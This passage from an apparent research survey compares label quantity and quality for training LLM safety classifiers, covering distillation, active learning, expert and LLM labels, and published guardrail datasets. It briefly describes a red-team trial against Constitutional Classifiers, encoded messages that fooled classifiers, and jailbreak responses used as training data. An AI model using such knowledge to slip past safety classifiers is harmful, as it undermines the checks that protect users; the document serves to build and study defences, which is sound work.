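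*PSRT* (2025) reports an even flatter curve, with no significant improvement on four safety benchmarks between 2,500 and 40,000 training examples. Its students were existing safety classifiers being trained to work faster, so the result applies to adapting a classifier and is weak evidence of how many labels it takes to build one.

Other students kept improving for longer. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, reports that average F1 rose with every increase in training data for students with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, though the gains were smaller in the second half of the dataset. The form of the labels made a larger difference. Students trained on harmful-or-harmless labels had an average F1 of about 68 out of 100. Using five grades of severity raised this to about 78, and training on the grades as points on a continuous scale raised it to between 80 and 81. With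 that method, going from 2 to 8 billion parameters added less than one point. A teacher can return a grade in the same call as a verdict, so asking for more detailed labels may improve a student more than buying additional ones.

Comparisons between whole datasets are harder to interpret. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that more training data and larger students both help, but it combined different datasets, so variety may have grown along with size. *TRACE* (2026) compares two published classifiers built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, trained on 2.80 million examples, had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-8B, trained on 1.19 million, but the paper acknowledges that differences in data quality, labelling and training could also explain the gap.

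### Using unlabelled texts

Dinută and colleagues tested whether unlabelled texts, which are often free, could replace some of the labels. They used semi-supervised learning, in which the student first trains on a small labelled set and then assigns its own labels to the remaining texts. When it is confident about a text, it trains on a reworded version with the same label, so that it learns to classify both wordings the same way. MultiMatch, the most successful variant for prompts, has three classifiers on top of one shared language model, and each learns from labels that the other two support.

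With 200 labels, MultiMatch raised F1 for prompts from 0.748 to 0.795. With 2,000 labels, it raised F1 from 0.828 to 0.856, about two thirds of the way to the score for the full set. The gains for responses were smaller, from 0.586 to 0.607 with 200 labels and from 0.689 to 0.704 with 2,000.

These gains depended on good rewordings. Two LLMs, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each rewrote every text while keeping its harmful or harmless meaning. Machine-translating prompts into another language and back worked less well. A buyer who must pay an LLM to rewrite 77,000 prompts twice might as well pay one to label them. The method therefore makes more sense when people supply the labels, or when the teacher is much more expensive than the rewriting model.

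### More examples or more variety

A larger training set usually contains more kinds of text, and in some experiments the variety may have mattered more than the number of examples. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) trained a 435-million-parameter student on WildGuardMix and then added between 20,000 and 100,000 synthetic prompts. Each prompt appeared once with a harmful response, once with a refusal and once alone. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, labelled all three versions, so 100,000 prompts required 300,000 labels.

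The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall and does not depend on a threshold. Its average over four benchmarks rose as they added prompts, but by less each time. They suspect that some of the later prompts were redundant. The table compares the student trained without synthetic prompts to the one trained with all 100,000, with results averaged over three runs.

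| Benchmark | No synthetic prompts | 100,000 synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.836 |

Nearly all the improvement came from two benchmarks, and the score on WildGuardMix, the source of the original training data, fell slightly. Testing only on WildGuardMix would have made the 300,000 extra labels seem useless. One explanation is that the synthetic prompts covered new subjects. When Lee and colleagues grouped similar prompts by computer, the number of groups rose from 65 to 332. Format may also have mattered, because the two benchmarks that improved contain only prompts, while the other two contain prompts with responses.

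The improvement was much smaller at a fixed threshold, where average F1 rose only from 0.727 to 0.736. The student's size also mattered. With the same training data, a version with 184 million parameters had an average area of 0.809, and one with 71 million had 0.759. The largest student beat its teacher, which scored 0.772, but it had also learned from the original WildGuardMix labels, so the teacher's verdicts alone do not account for its score.

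Lee and colleagues also tried softer labels by smoothing the teacher's probabilities, but hard labels worked best. This does not contradict the theory of soft labels, because a smoothed confidence score is different from a measured share of harmful answers, and smoothing can blur a clear verdict.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested the effect of variety more directly, using classifiers that block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. An LLM generated the training texts from written lists of permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and other transformed versions. They trained versions of the commercial LLM Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of the data and measured recall while holding the false-positive rate below a fixed limit. Recall rose substantially with more data.

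In a separate experiment, the researchers used a quarter of the training data and varied only the number of transformations, and recall generally rose with that number too. The paper plots both curves but doesn't state their values in the text, and it omits some details of the system for security reasons. Its results support buying varied examples but don't show how many to buy.

### A comparison with human labels

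Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, measured 28 learning curves for African-language texts with human labels. Their classifier uses counts of short letter sequences, much like the simple one that nearly caught up with Laya. They trained it on 25 to 800 labels and on each full training set, with three random draws at each size below the full set.

Classifiers that sort news articles by topic needed a median of 800 labels across 16 languages to reach 95% of their full-data macro-F1. The experiment tested no label counts between 400 and 800, and a fitted curve put the median at 575. Shona needed only 200 labels, while five languages were still improving when their data ran out, at between 608 and 1,128 articles.

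Judging the sentiment of tweets took far more labels. In 11 of 12 languages, the classifier did not reach the 95% mark before the full training set was used. The median requirement, estimated from fitted curves, was about 2,300 labels, and the highest was about 8,000. Detecting harmful messages may be closer to this task than to sorting news, because it also depends on tone and deals with short, messy texts. The 95% target is relative to the full-data score, so a larger training set can raise the target, and a classifier can reach it without being good. For Amharic tweets, the full-data score was only 0.40.

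The Amharic results also show how a changed base rate can harm a classifier. 52% of the training tweets were neutral, but 67% of the test tweets were negative. With 100 labels the classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.09, because it had mostly learned the wrong proportions. A safety classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts faces a similar problem when only 1% of real texts are harmful.

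Vangala and colleagues also tested whether labels from other languages could make up for a shortage in one language. When a language had only 25 labelled news articles, adding the data from all the other languages raised macro-F1 by 0.20 on average. The benefit was gone by 800 labels, and with the full dataset the additional data lowered the score in 9 of 16 languages. Publicly available safety datasets could similarly help a new project while it has few labels of its own.

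### New kinds of text and new attacks

With enough runs, a learning curve gives a reasonable estimate of how much the next doubling of labels will help for one student, one source of labels and one kind of text. Its slope can be quite different on other texts. Dinută and colleagues trained only on WildGuardMix but also tested on prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels raised MultiMatch's F1 from 0.795 to 0.856 on WildGuardMix, but its F1 on OpenAI's prompts fell slightly, from 0.589 to 0.585. Ordinary training on 2,000 labels scored higher on OpenAI's prompts, at 0.659.

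A very large training set does not guarantee accuracy on new prompts either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts, and Qwen3Guard-8B, which was trained on 1.19 million examples, had the largest drop. The new set is small, and some classifiers may have been trained on the public prompts, but a buyer who relies on public benchmarks to choose a training set size would face the same problem.

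Attackers make forecasting harder because they change their methods in response to the classifier. Sharma and colleagues tested their final classifiers on 5,681 attacks built with techniques that were absent from the training data. This test was stricter than most, but the list of attacks was fixed in advance, so it couldn't measure resistance to people who adapt. They tested that in a separate trial of an earlier version, which an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat. No participant found a method that worked on all ten target questions, but that version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Because the trial tested only one finished system, it can't be used to estimate how many labels such resistance takes.

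A few labelled examples of the kind a classifier gets wrong can help more than doubling the existing training set again. Lee and colleagues found that both their student and its teacher did poorly on encoded messages, each scoring below 0.5 on area under the precision-recall curve. They then trained the student further on a mixture of WildGuardMix and a dataset of 25 encoded examples. Its score on encoded messages from that dataset rose above 0.9, while its score on WildGuardMix stayed above 0.8.

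## Experiments on which examples to label and who labels them

Most of the learning curves above came from random samples of one pool, with one source of labels per curve. A buyer can also choose which texts to label and whom to pay for the labels. In active learning, researchers train the student on a small labelled set, use it to score the unlabelled texts, buy labels for the texts it should learn most from, and train it again. These are usually the texts the student is least certain about, which in a two-class task are those scored near 0.5.

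Early results for harmful text were encouraging. In a simulation on datasets that already had labels, *Is More Data Better?* (2022) found that a classifier of abusive language needed labels for only 300 of 20,000 examples (1.5%) to outscore a fully supervised baseline. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) describes similar work in which an LLM did the labelling and students trained on a few hundred labels outperformed their teacher. A buyer can afford to have experts write a few hundred labels, but if the student needs tens of thousands, a teacher may be the only affordable source.

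### A few hundred boundary cases at Google

The most striking result for small training sets comes from Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. They trained LLMs to recognise unsafe ad content and compared about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers with fewer than 500 from experts. Their selection loop, with clickbait as the example, works like this:

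1. An LLM with no training for the task reads a description of clickbait and labels a large collection of ads.
2. A program groups the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ads, and does the same separately for those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the LLM may be confusing the two.
3. In each overlap, the program finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels, and experts decide which label each ad should have. If there are too many pairs for the budget, those that cover more of the range of ads go first.
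4. The researchers split the experts' labels at random. They use one part to test the model and the other to train it further.
5. The improved model starts the next round. The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

Krause and Chang measured success with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement and corrects for chance. They chose it over precision and recall because those need a correct answer for every ad, and even policy experts disagree about some ads. By common convention, a kappa above 0.4 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is exceptionally good.

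The models were Gemini Nano-1 and Nano-2, two small Google LLMs with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. The table gives each model's kappa with the experts on an easier and a harder task.

| Task | Model | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25B | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
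| Harder | 3.25B | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

About 40% of the selected ads broke the policy. If the model also flagged 40%, it would agree with the experts on 52% of ads by chance. The larger model's rise in kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 would then mean agreeing with them on 79% of ads instead of 69%. The experts agreed with each other on about 91%. The smaller model performed about the same when trained on expert labels, though it used only a tiny fraction as many.

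The gain is less certain on the harder task than on the easier one. Krause and Chang tested the model on only about 150 ads for the harder task, so a kappa of 0.38 has a standard error of roughly 0.08. They report no error bars or results from repeated runs.

Experts supplied all the final labels and the LLM only helped to find the ads, so the experiment doesn't show that 450 labels from a teacher would work as well. It also changed which ads were labelled and who labelled them at the same time. About 95% of the crowd-labelled ads were benign, while the experts labelled boundary cases with far more violations. The crowdworkers were also less accurate, with a kappa against the experts of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang did not report a model trained on expert labels for 450 randomly chosen ads, or on crowd labels for the boundary cases, so their results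 don't show how much of the difference came from better selection and how much from better labelling.

The test may also have favoured the expert-trained models, because its ads came from the same selection loop as their training ads and had the same high share of violations. A model trained on 95% benign ads would tend to flag too few of the test ads, much as the Amharic classifier in the previous section learned the wrong proportions. Rebalancing the crowd labels or lowering the model's threshold might have closed some of the gap.

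The number of labels also understates the work. Two experts rated each ad, and the loop needed test ads as well as training ads, so the easier task took about 1,300 expert judgements. Before that, an LLM had to label the large collection from which the program chose the pairs of ads. Krause and Chang say that label quality must exceed a kappa of 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. The experts' labels on the harder task fell just short of that, but the larger model still improved.

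### A judge trained on 300 examples

In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a safety judge on even fewer examples. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general LLM with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to decide whether an answer to a harmful prompt would really help the person asking.

The labels for the 300 examples came from a word-overlap score and from humans, not from an LLM teacher. For 200 of the examples, the researchers ranked a set of jailbreak responses (answers obtained by tricking a model) by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in a harmful reference answer that also appear in the response. They kept the top 100 and bottom 100 and converted the scores into soft labels near 1 and 0. Humans labelled the other 100 examples, half of which were harmful.

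The test set pairs each harmful prompt with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, which include refusals, off-topic answers and useless ones. For each prompt, a judge gets half credit if it scores every harmful answer above every safe one, and up to full credit if it also scores them above the irrelevant and useless ones. The trained judge averaged 0.896, compared with 0.823 for the word-overlap measure on its own and 0.786 for GPT-4o with a similar prompt. Much of the trained judge's advantage over GPT-4o came from answers that promise help but don't give it, such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide after it. The trained judge scored 0.967 at separating these from harmful answers, and GPT-4o scored 0.679. The trained judge was slightly worse than GPT-4o on refusals, at 0.934 against 0.949.

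The results were much closer on an outside benchmark, HarmBench. On its human-labelled examples, the trained judge agreed with people 82.9% of the time and HarmBench's own classifier 82.5%. The set has fewer than 650 examples, so the difference is at most three examples. Yang, Zheng and colleagues tried only one training set size and did not report how the 7-billion-parameter model scored before training. The model may already have been able to do most of the task, in which case the 300 examples mainly taught it a stricter definition of harm.

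Yang, Zheng and colleagues kept the clearest cases and dropped everything in between, whereas in the Google work Krause and Chang sought out the most confusable ads. Both choices make sense given how the examples were labelled. Experts can settle a borderline case, but word overlap is a crude measure and is most likely to be right at the extremes.

### Many cheap labels for TikTok comments

If the teacher's labels are cheap enough, a buyer can label every example instead of selecting some. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compared this option with active learning and with human labels, using student classifiers that detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments.

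The researchers collected about 278,000 comments from the accounts of six German political parties and had an LLM pick out the 25,974 that discussed immigration. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled all of these, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them. Between three and six workers labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority label became the gold label. The other 3,800 were labelled by one worker each and were used as training data. There were therefore at most 3,800 human labels for training, compared with up to 24,774 from GPT-5.2, which is the whole pool minus the gold set.

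The students were four encoders (language models that classify a text instead of writing an answer) with 110 to 278 million parameters. The table gives their macro-F1 on the gold test comments, averaged over ten runs. "Uncertain" means the researchers used active learning to choose the comments for which the student's predictions were least certain.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
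|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 random, people | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 uncertain, people | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 530 random, GPT-5.2 | 0.713 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.703 |
| 530 uncertain, GPT-5.2 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| 3,800, people | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800, GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774, GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

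With 3,800 labels, three students performed almost the same whether people or GPT-5.2 had labelled the examples, and the fourth did better with GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool, three of the four students scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher than their human-trained versions, at about a tenth of the labelling cost. Any bias in the test would probably have been against GPT-5.2, because the same six people supplied the gold labels and the human training labels. The result also held when Hakimi and colleagues replaced the majority verdicts with soft labels that reflected how much the workers had disagreed.

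The exception was german-bert, whose score fell from 0.736 to 0.718 when the number of GPT-5.2 labels rose from 3,800 to 24,774. But when the labels came from Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight LLM, its score rose from 0.708 to 0.739 over the same range. A few failed training runs could explain the drop. Across all four students, scores from the full GPT-5.2 set had a standard deviation of 0.053, compared with 0.018 for the full Qwen3.5 set. Model size is an unlikely cause, because gbert-base also has 110 million parameters and improved. A buyer who had tested only german-bert with GPT-5.2 labels would have concluded that the last 21,000 labels were harmful.

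### Four ways of choosing examples, and random choice

Hakimi and colleagues gave active learning a thorough trial. Each student began with 30 labelled comments and received 50 more in each of ten rounds. The researchers compared random choice with four rules:

- Entropy chooses the comments whose scores are closest to 0.5.
- BALD scores each comment ten times with random parts of the student switched off. It chooses comments on which the ten versions give confident but conflicting verdicts.
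- Core-Set ignores the verdicts and chooses comments that are least like any already labelled.
- BADGE estimates how each comment would change the student's last layer, and chooses comments that would change it a lot and in different ways.

No selection rule reliably beat random choice. Entropy came closest, with the highest average score over the ten rounds in 11 of the 12 combinations of student and label source, but on average it led random choice by only about 0.01. In the last round, its lead averaged 0.016 with human labels and 0.002 with GPT-5.2 labels. Going from 530 random GPT-5.2 labels to 3,800 raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.035, so with a cheap teacher it is better to buy more labels than to choose them carefully. When people do the labelling, a gain of 0.016 without extra labels might still be worthwhile.

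Selecting the comments a student is least certain about may help less when a teacher labels them. Those comments are often ambiguous, so the teacher is also more likely to mislabel them. The smaller average gain with GPT-5.2 labels fits this explanation, but the differences are too small to confirm it.

### One question or two

The wording of the teacher's prompt mattered more than the selection rule. The crowdworkers answered two questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 received the same two questions in one run and a single prompt for the final label in another.

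| Teacher and prompt | Share of pool labelled hostile | Agreement with gold labels | Average macro-F1, 3,800 labels | Average macro-F1, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 21.8% | 84.4% | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 30.6% | 80.3% | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 30.2% | 77.3% | 0.706 | 0.745 |

According to the gold labels, 21.7% of comments were hostile, so GPT-5.2 flagged far too many when asked a single question. It tended to treat any angry comment about an immigration topic as hostile to immigrants. Among comments on welfare and economic competition, people marked 33% as hostile, while GPT-5.2 marked 62% when asked one question and 34% when asked two.

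At 3,800 labels, the two-question prompt raised every student's macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05. If the errors were random, then by the noise formula 3,800 labels would be equivalent to about 1,800 clean ones at 84.4% agreement and about 1,130 at 77.3%. A better prompt would then have had the same effect as increasing the number of labels by more than half. On the full pool, the advantage nearly vanished, and german-bert did better with the single-question labels.

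The two prompts also differed in other ways. The two-question prompt included the crowdworkers' German guidelines and required a one-sentence reason for each answer. The single-question prompt was in English, did not require reasons, and counted opposition to immigration policies as hostile. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the clearer definition or the written reasons. Splitting the question did not help with comments on border control. GPT-5.2 labelled 82% of them as hostile when it answered two questions and 78% when it answered one, while people labelled only 33% as hostile. These comments make up 1% of the test set, so the error hardly affects the overall score. A buyer who cares about one subject would need to check it separately.

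Before paying for a full set of labels, a buyer can compare several prompts on a few hundred gold examples. The buyer can also use these examples to raise the threshold of a student that flags too much. The students trained on single-question labels worked best with thresholds of 0.55 to 0.65, compared with 0.47 to 0.56 for the others.

### More confident mistakes

Students trained on LLM labels made a larger share of their errors with high confidence than those trained on human labels. The share of errors with a confidence above 0.9 was 2 to 14% with human labels, 11 to 30% with the full GPT-5.2 set, and 21 to 39% with the full Qwen3.5 set. If only uncertain cases go to a human reviewer, training on LLM labels would therefore leave the reviewer seeing a smaller share of the mistakes.

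Hakimi and colleagues attribute the difference to LLM labels in general, since it appeared with both LLMs and with every prompt. This may be because an LLM applies the same mistaken rule each time, whereas six people make different mistakes, which blur the pattern the student learns. Khan and Misri's student likewise became less confident when its labels contained random errors. But the human-trained students had 3,800 labels and the LLM-trained ones nearly 25,000, so the larger training set may also have raised confidence.

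### Experts against an LLM on cybersecurity tweets

Human labels did better when experts wrote them. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained student models to recognise tweets that report a specific cyber threat, such as a named piece of malware. Two specialists labelled 2,000 tweets. The researchers discarded the 103 on which the two disagreed and set aside 400 for testing, which left 1,497 for training. Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with the specialists on about 90% of a sample, labelled another 11,451 tweets.

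The table gives the F1 of four encoders that had already been trained on cybersecurity text, averaged over five runs.

| Student | 1,497 LLM labels | 11,451 LLM labels | 1,497 expert labels | Expert and LLM labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| CySecBERT | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| SecRoBERTa | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SecureBERT-2.0 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.945 |

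With equal numbers of labels, students trained on expert labels beat those trained on LLM labels by 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Using 7.6 times as many LLM labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. For CTI-BERT, the extra 10,000 labels closed 0.7 points of the 3.0-point gap, so matching the expert-trained students this way would take a very large number of labels, if it is possible at all. Choosing the teacher and labelling all the tweets cost less than 70 cents.

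Adding the LLM labels to the expert ones lowered the scores of three of the four students. The LLM labels outnumbered the expert ones by almost eight to one, so the students learned mostly from the less reliable source. Giving the expert labels more weight or training on them last might avoid this, but Kurniawan and colleagues did not report trying either.

The differences are consistent across the four students but not firmly established. Five runs are too few for any pairwise comparison to reach the usual level of statistical significance, and the researchers drew the smaller set of LLM labels only once. Discarding the disputed tweets also helped the expert-trained students, because their training data and the test set contained only tweets on which two specialists agreed, whereas the LLM had to label the unclear ones too.

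### Choosing by the teacher's confidence and the student's doubt

A third approach is to have the teacher label everything and then train on only some of the results. Li and colleagues, whose randomly trained students were more accurate than their teacher, developed a method that keeps a text at each training step only if the teacher is confident and the student is uncertain. The teacher is confident when it gives its chosen label a high probability, and the student is uncertain when its probabilities are spread over several labels. The thresholds differ between classes and adjust as training proceeds.

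The student learns more from texts that are hard for it to classify, so the method selects such texts, as Krause and Chang did, but avoids those the teacher is likely to mislabel. The table gives the students' accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | All labels | Random selection | Confident teacher, uncertain student | Share of training samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 69.0% | 70.4% | 73.5% | 3.7% |
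| Questions and answers | 65.4% | 65.9% | 66.8% | 33.8% |
| Emotions in tweets | 64.6% | 64.6% | 67.0% | 24.2% |
| Scientific papers | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 33.6% |
| Biographies | 76.0% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 10.2% |

The method beat random selection by 0.8 to 3.1 points, and accuracy fell when Li and colleagues removed either of its two tests. It saves training time but doesn't reduce labelling costs, because the teacher has to label every text before the method can check the teacher's confidence. The last column counts a text again each time the student trains on it, so 3.7% isn't the share of labels that a buyer would need. To save teacher calls, a buyer would have to choose texts by the student's uncertainty alone, as in the TikTok experiment, where the benefit was negligible.

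None of Li and colleagues' datasets concerned safety, and the method could have a weakness on harmful text. If a teacher confidently labelled veiled threats as harmless while the student was still unsure about them, these texts would pass both tests, and the method would concentrate on labels that teach the student a consistent mistake.

Another way to get more reliable labels is to have different LLMs vote on them. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) tests this on four datasets. The vote was more accurate than the better of Mistral and Qwen by 7.5 and 5.5 points on the two datasets where both were least accurate, and by less than a point on the other two. This suggests voting is worth considering mainly for tasks that single teachers label less accurately.

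### Why the results differ

Label quality is the explanation with the best experimental support. The TikTok and cybersecurity experiments both varied the source of the labels while keeping their number fixed. They reached different conclusions about how LLM labels compare with human ones, but they collected their human labels differently. On TikTok, one crowdworker labelled each training comment, and pairs of workers had an average kappa of only 0.47. In the cybersecurity experiment, two specialists had to agree, and their kappa was 0.89 before the researchers removed the disputed tweets. GPT-5.2 could match the crowdworkers, but Llama-3.3-70B could not match the specialists. The TikTok task was also more subjective, which explains part of the difference in kappa. Tian et al. (2026) similarly rank labels from policy experts and trained specialists as the most trustworthy, and consider the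 large workforce of ordinary reviewers easier to expand but less reliable.

The choice of teacher and prompt also changed the results on TikTok. All four students did worse, by 0.002 to 0.033, when trained on 3,800 labels from Qwen3.5 than on 3,800 from crowdworkers. Training on the full pool of Qwen3.5 labels closed this gap on average. More labels can therefore make up for a somewhat worse teacher, at least when the alternative is a single crowdworker.

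Differences between the pools of texts could explain why selection seemed to help so much at Google and so little on TikTok, but nobody has tested this directly. Fewer than 1% of Google's ads were clickbait, so 450 random ads would include at most four or five examples of it. The selection loop raised the share to about 40%. On TikTok, an LLM had already filtered the comments before active learning began, which raised the share of hostile ones. If the filter missed nothing, about 2% of all the comments were hostile, so 530 random ones would have included about 11, compared with about 120 in the filtered pool. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to unfiltered pools. Testing this would require running the same selection rules on both the filtered and the unfiltered comments. *Is More Data Better?* points out that most earlier active-learning studies kept each dataset's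 own share of abuse, so they could not isolate the effect of rarity.

The rarity of violations can't fully explain Google's result, though. About 5% of the 100,000 crowd-labelled ads broke the policy, so that training set contained some 5,000 violations, around 30 times as many as the expert-labelled one. The crowd-trained model still did worse. Poorer labels, class imbalance and the lack of boundary cases could all be reasons.

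The student's size may also matter. Of these experiments, only Google's varied size while keeping the type of model the same, and only its larger model gained from expert labels. Two sizes are too few to locate a threshold, and the result is weak evidence about encoders with 100 to 300 million parameters. What the student can do before training could matter more than its size. Google's models and the judge in *HarmMetric Eval* were general LLMs that could attempt the task from a written description, so a few hundred examples only had to correct where they drew the boundary. The TikTok encoders began with an untrained final layer and had to learn the whole distinction from their labels. This could explain why they kept improving up to 3,800 labels and usually beyond, but confirming it would require comparing both kinds of student on the same labels.

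## The training sets behind published safety classifiers

Developers have trained published safety classifiers on between about 10,000 and 2.8 million examples. In 2024 the research institute Ai2 used 86,759 to train WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team used more than 1.19 million, according to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

Most of the sizes in the table come from *TRACE*, which tested 18 safety classifiers and lists their training data. For some classifiers, it gives the source of the data but not who labelled it. The figures for Nvidia's two Nemotron classifiers come from Dinută and colleagues and from *CultureGuard* (2025), which introduced the later one.

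| Classifier | Year | Parameters | Training examples | Source of data or labels | Reason found for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 2023 | 7B | 13,997 | Public and in-house data | None |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 | 2B, 9B | 10,500 | Public and in-house data | None |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 2024 | 7B | 86,759 | Mostly GPT-generated; accounts of the labels differ | None |
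| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 2025 | 8B | about 34,000 (Aegis 2.0 dataset) | People and a jury of LLMs | None |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 2025 | 8B | 386,000 | English datasets converted to other languages | Existing data in nine languages |
| PolyGuard (Carnegie Mellon, Ai2) | 2025 | 0.5B, 8B | 1.91 million | Corpus in 17 languages | None |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 1.19 million | People and a vote of Qwen models | None |
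| Octopus (Alibaba) | 2026 | 14B | 200,000 | S-Eval, a public collection of test prompts | None |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba) | 2026 | 0.6B, 8B | 2.80 million | Public and in-house data | None |
| Students of da Cruz Filho and colleagues | 2026 | 4M to 0.5B | 75,022 or 97,354 | Llama Guard 3 8B, one call each | Size of the public datasets used |

### How the sets reached their size

Developers rarely explain how they chose the size of their training sets. In *Llama Guard* (2023), Meta's researchers write that they trust their labels but do not claim that the examples cover their whole safety policy. A few developers have compared training sets of several sizes, as in HarmAug and Nvidia's work on its reasoning student. Nvidia's student needed only 5,000 examples from WildGuard's dataset to match its score with the full set, so the 86,759 examples that Ai2 used are not a minimum.

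The size of a training set often depends on what data already exist. *GLiGuard* (2026) reuses WildGuard's training set and its safety labels. GPT-4.1 added labels for the type of harm and the jailbreak method, but only to examples already marked unsafe. *GLiGuard* describes WildGuard's original labels as human, but Dinută and colleagues mention human annotation only for the 5,000 test examples and say that GPT generated 85% of the training set.

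*Granite Guardian* (2024) describes how IBM built its training data in rounds. People first labelled 7,000 prompt-response pairs. IBM trained an early version of the classifier on these, used it to score more pairs, and had people label the ones it rated about equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The entropy rule in the TikTok experiment selects the same kind of example.

Translation can make a training set look much larger than the number of labels behind it. The 386,000 examples for Nemotron v3 cover nine languages, or about 43,000 per language. *TRACE* gives 514,617 for the same dataset, which is also about 43,000 per language if Nvidia later expanded it to twelve. PolyGuard's 1.91 million examples average about 112,000 per language across 17 languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) has 25,007 training examples in each language and keeps the original datasets' safety labels for the translated texts.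 For a buyer who needs one language, the size per language is the better figure to compare with a budget.

### Correcting labels in a large set

The Qwen team had several Qwen models vote on each unlabelled example, and the combined verdicts had an F1 above 0.9 on a set labelled by people. The team then split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair labelled the half it wasn't trained on, and the team marked examples as "controversial" where the pair disagreed. Finally, the team corrected remaining errors by training Qwen3-32B, a larger model, on one half and using it to relabel the other.

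That last correction raised the 4-billion-parameter classifier's average F1 by between 0.5 and 1.1 points out of 100, without any new texts. The "controversial" label had a larger effect on some tests. Counting controversial texts as safe raised F1 from 71.1 to 80.9 on ToxicChat and from 70.2 to 80.2 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, counting them as unsafe worked better. The report's averages use whichever setting scored higher on each benchmark, so they somewhat overstate the performance a user would get, since the user would have to choose the setting in advance.

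Removing bad training examples can also help. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter student at Apple and removed the examples it still fitted poorly after several passes. F1 rose on all four test sets, including from 0.829 to 0.867 on WildGuard's and from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat. The area under the precision-recall curve fell slightly on two of the sets, so part of the F1 gain may have come from a better threshold.

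They also added 10,000 examples written by an LLM that had been trained on texts the student found difficult. The student's F1 improved on three of the four test sets but fell from 0.686 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. The researchers then rewarded the LLM for writing examples that the student got wrong, and it began to produce unsafe texts where safe ones were wanted, and the reverse. After two rounds of this, F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 0.470.

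Some checks of label quality cover very few examples. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people reviewed 128 examples; one agreed with every label and the other with all but one. Even if reviewers find no errors in 128 examples, the true error rate could still be about 2%.

### Why size does not predict the score

ShieldGemma's training set is about an eighth the size of WildGuard's. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma still scores higher than WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation prompts, with an F1 of 82.1 against 72.1 in the Qwen team's tests, but lower on WildGuard's own test prompts, with 54.2 against 88.9. The two test sets define harm differently, and a classifier does best when the test follows a policy similar to the one used to label its training data, so adding labels made under a different policy would not close either gap.

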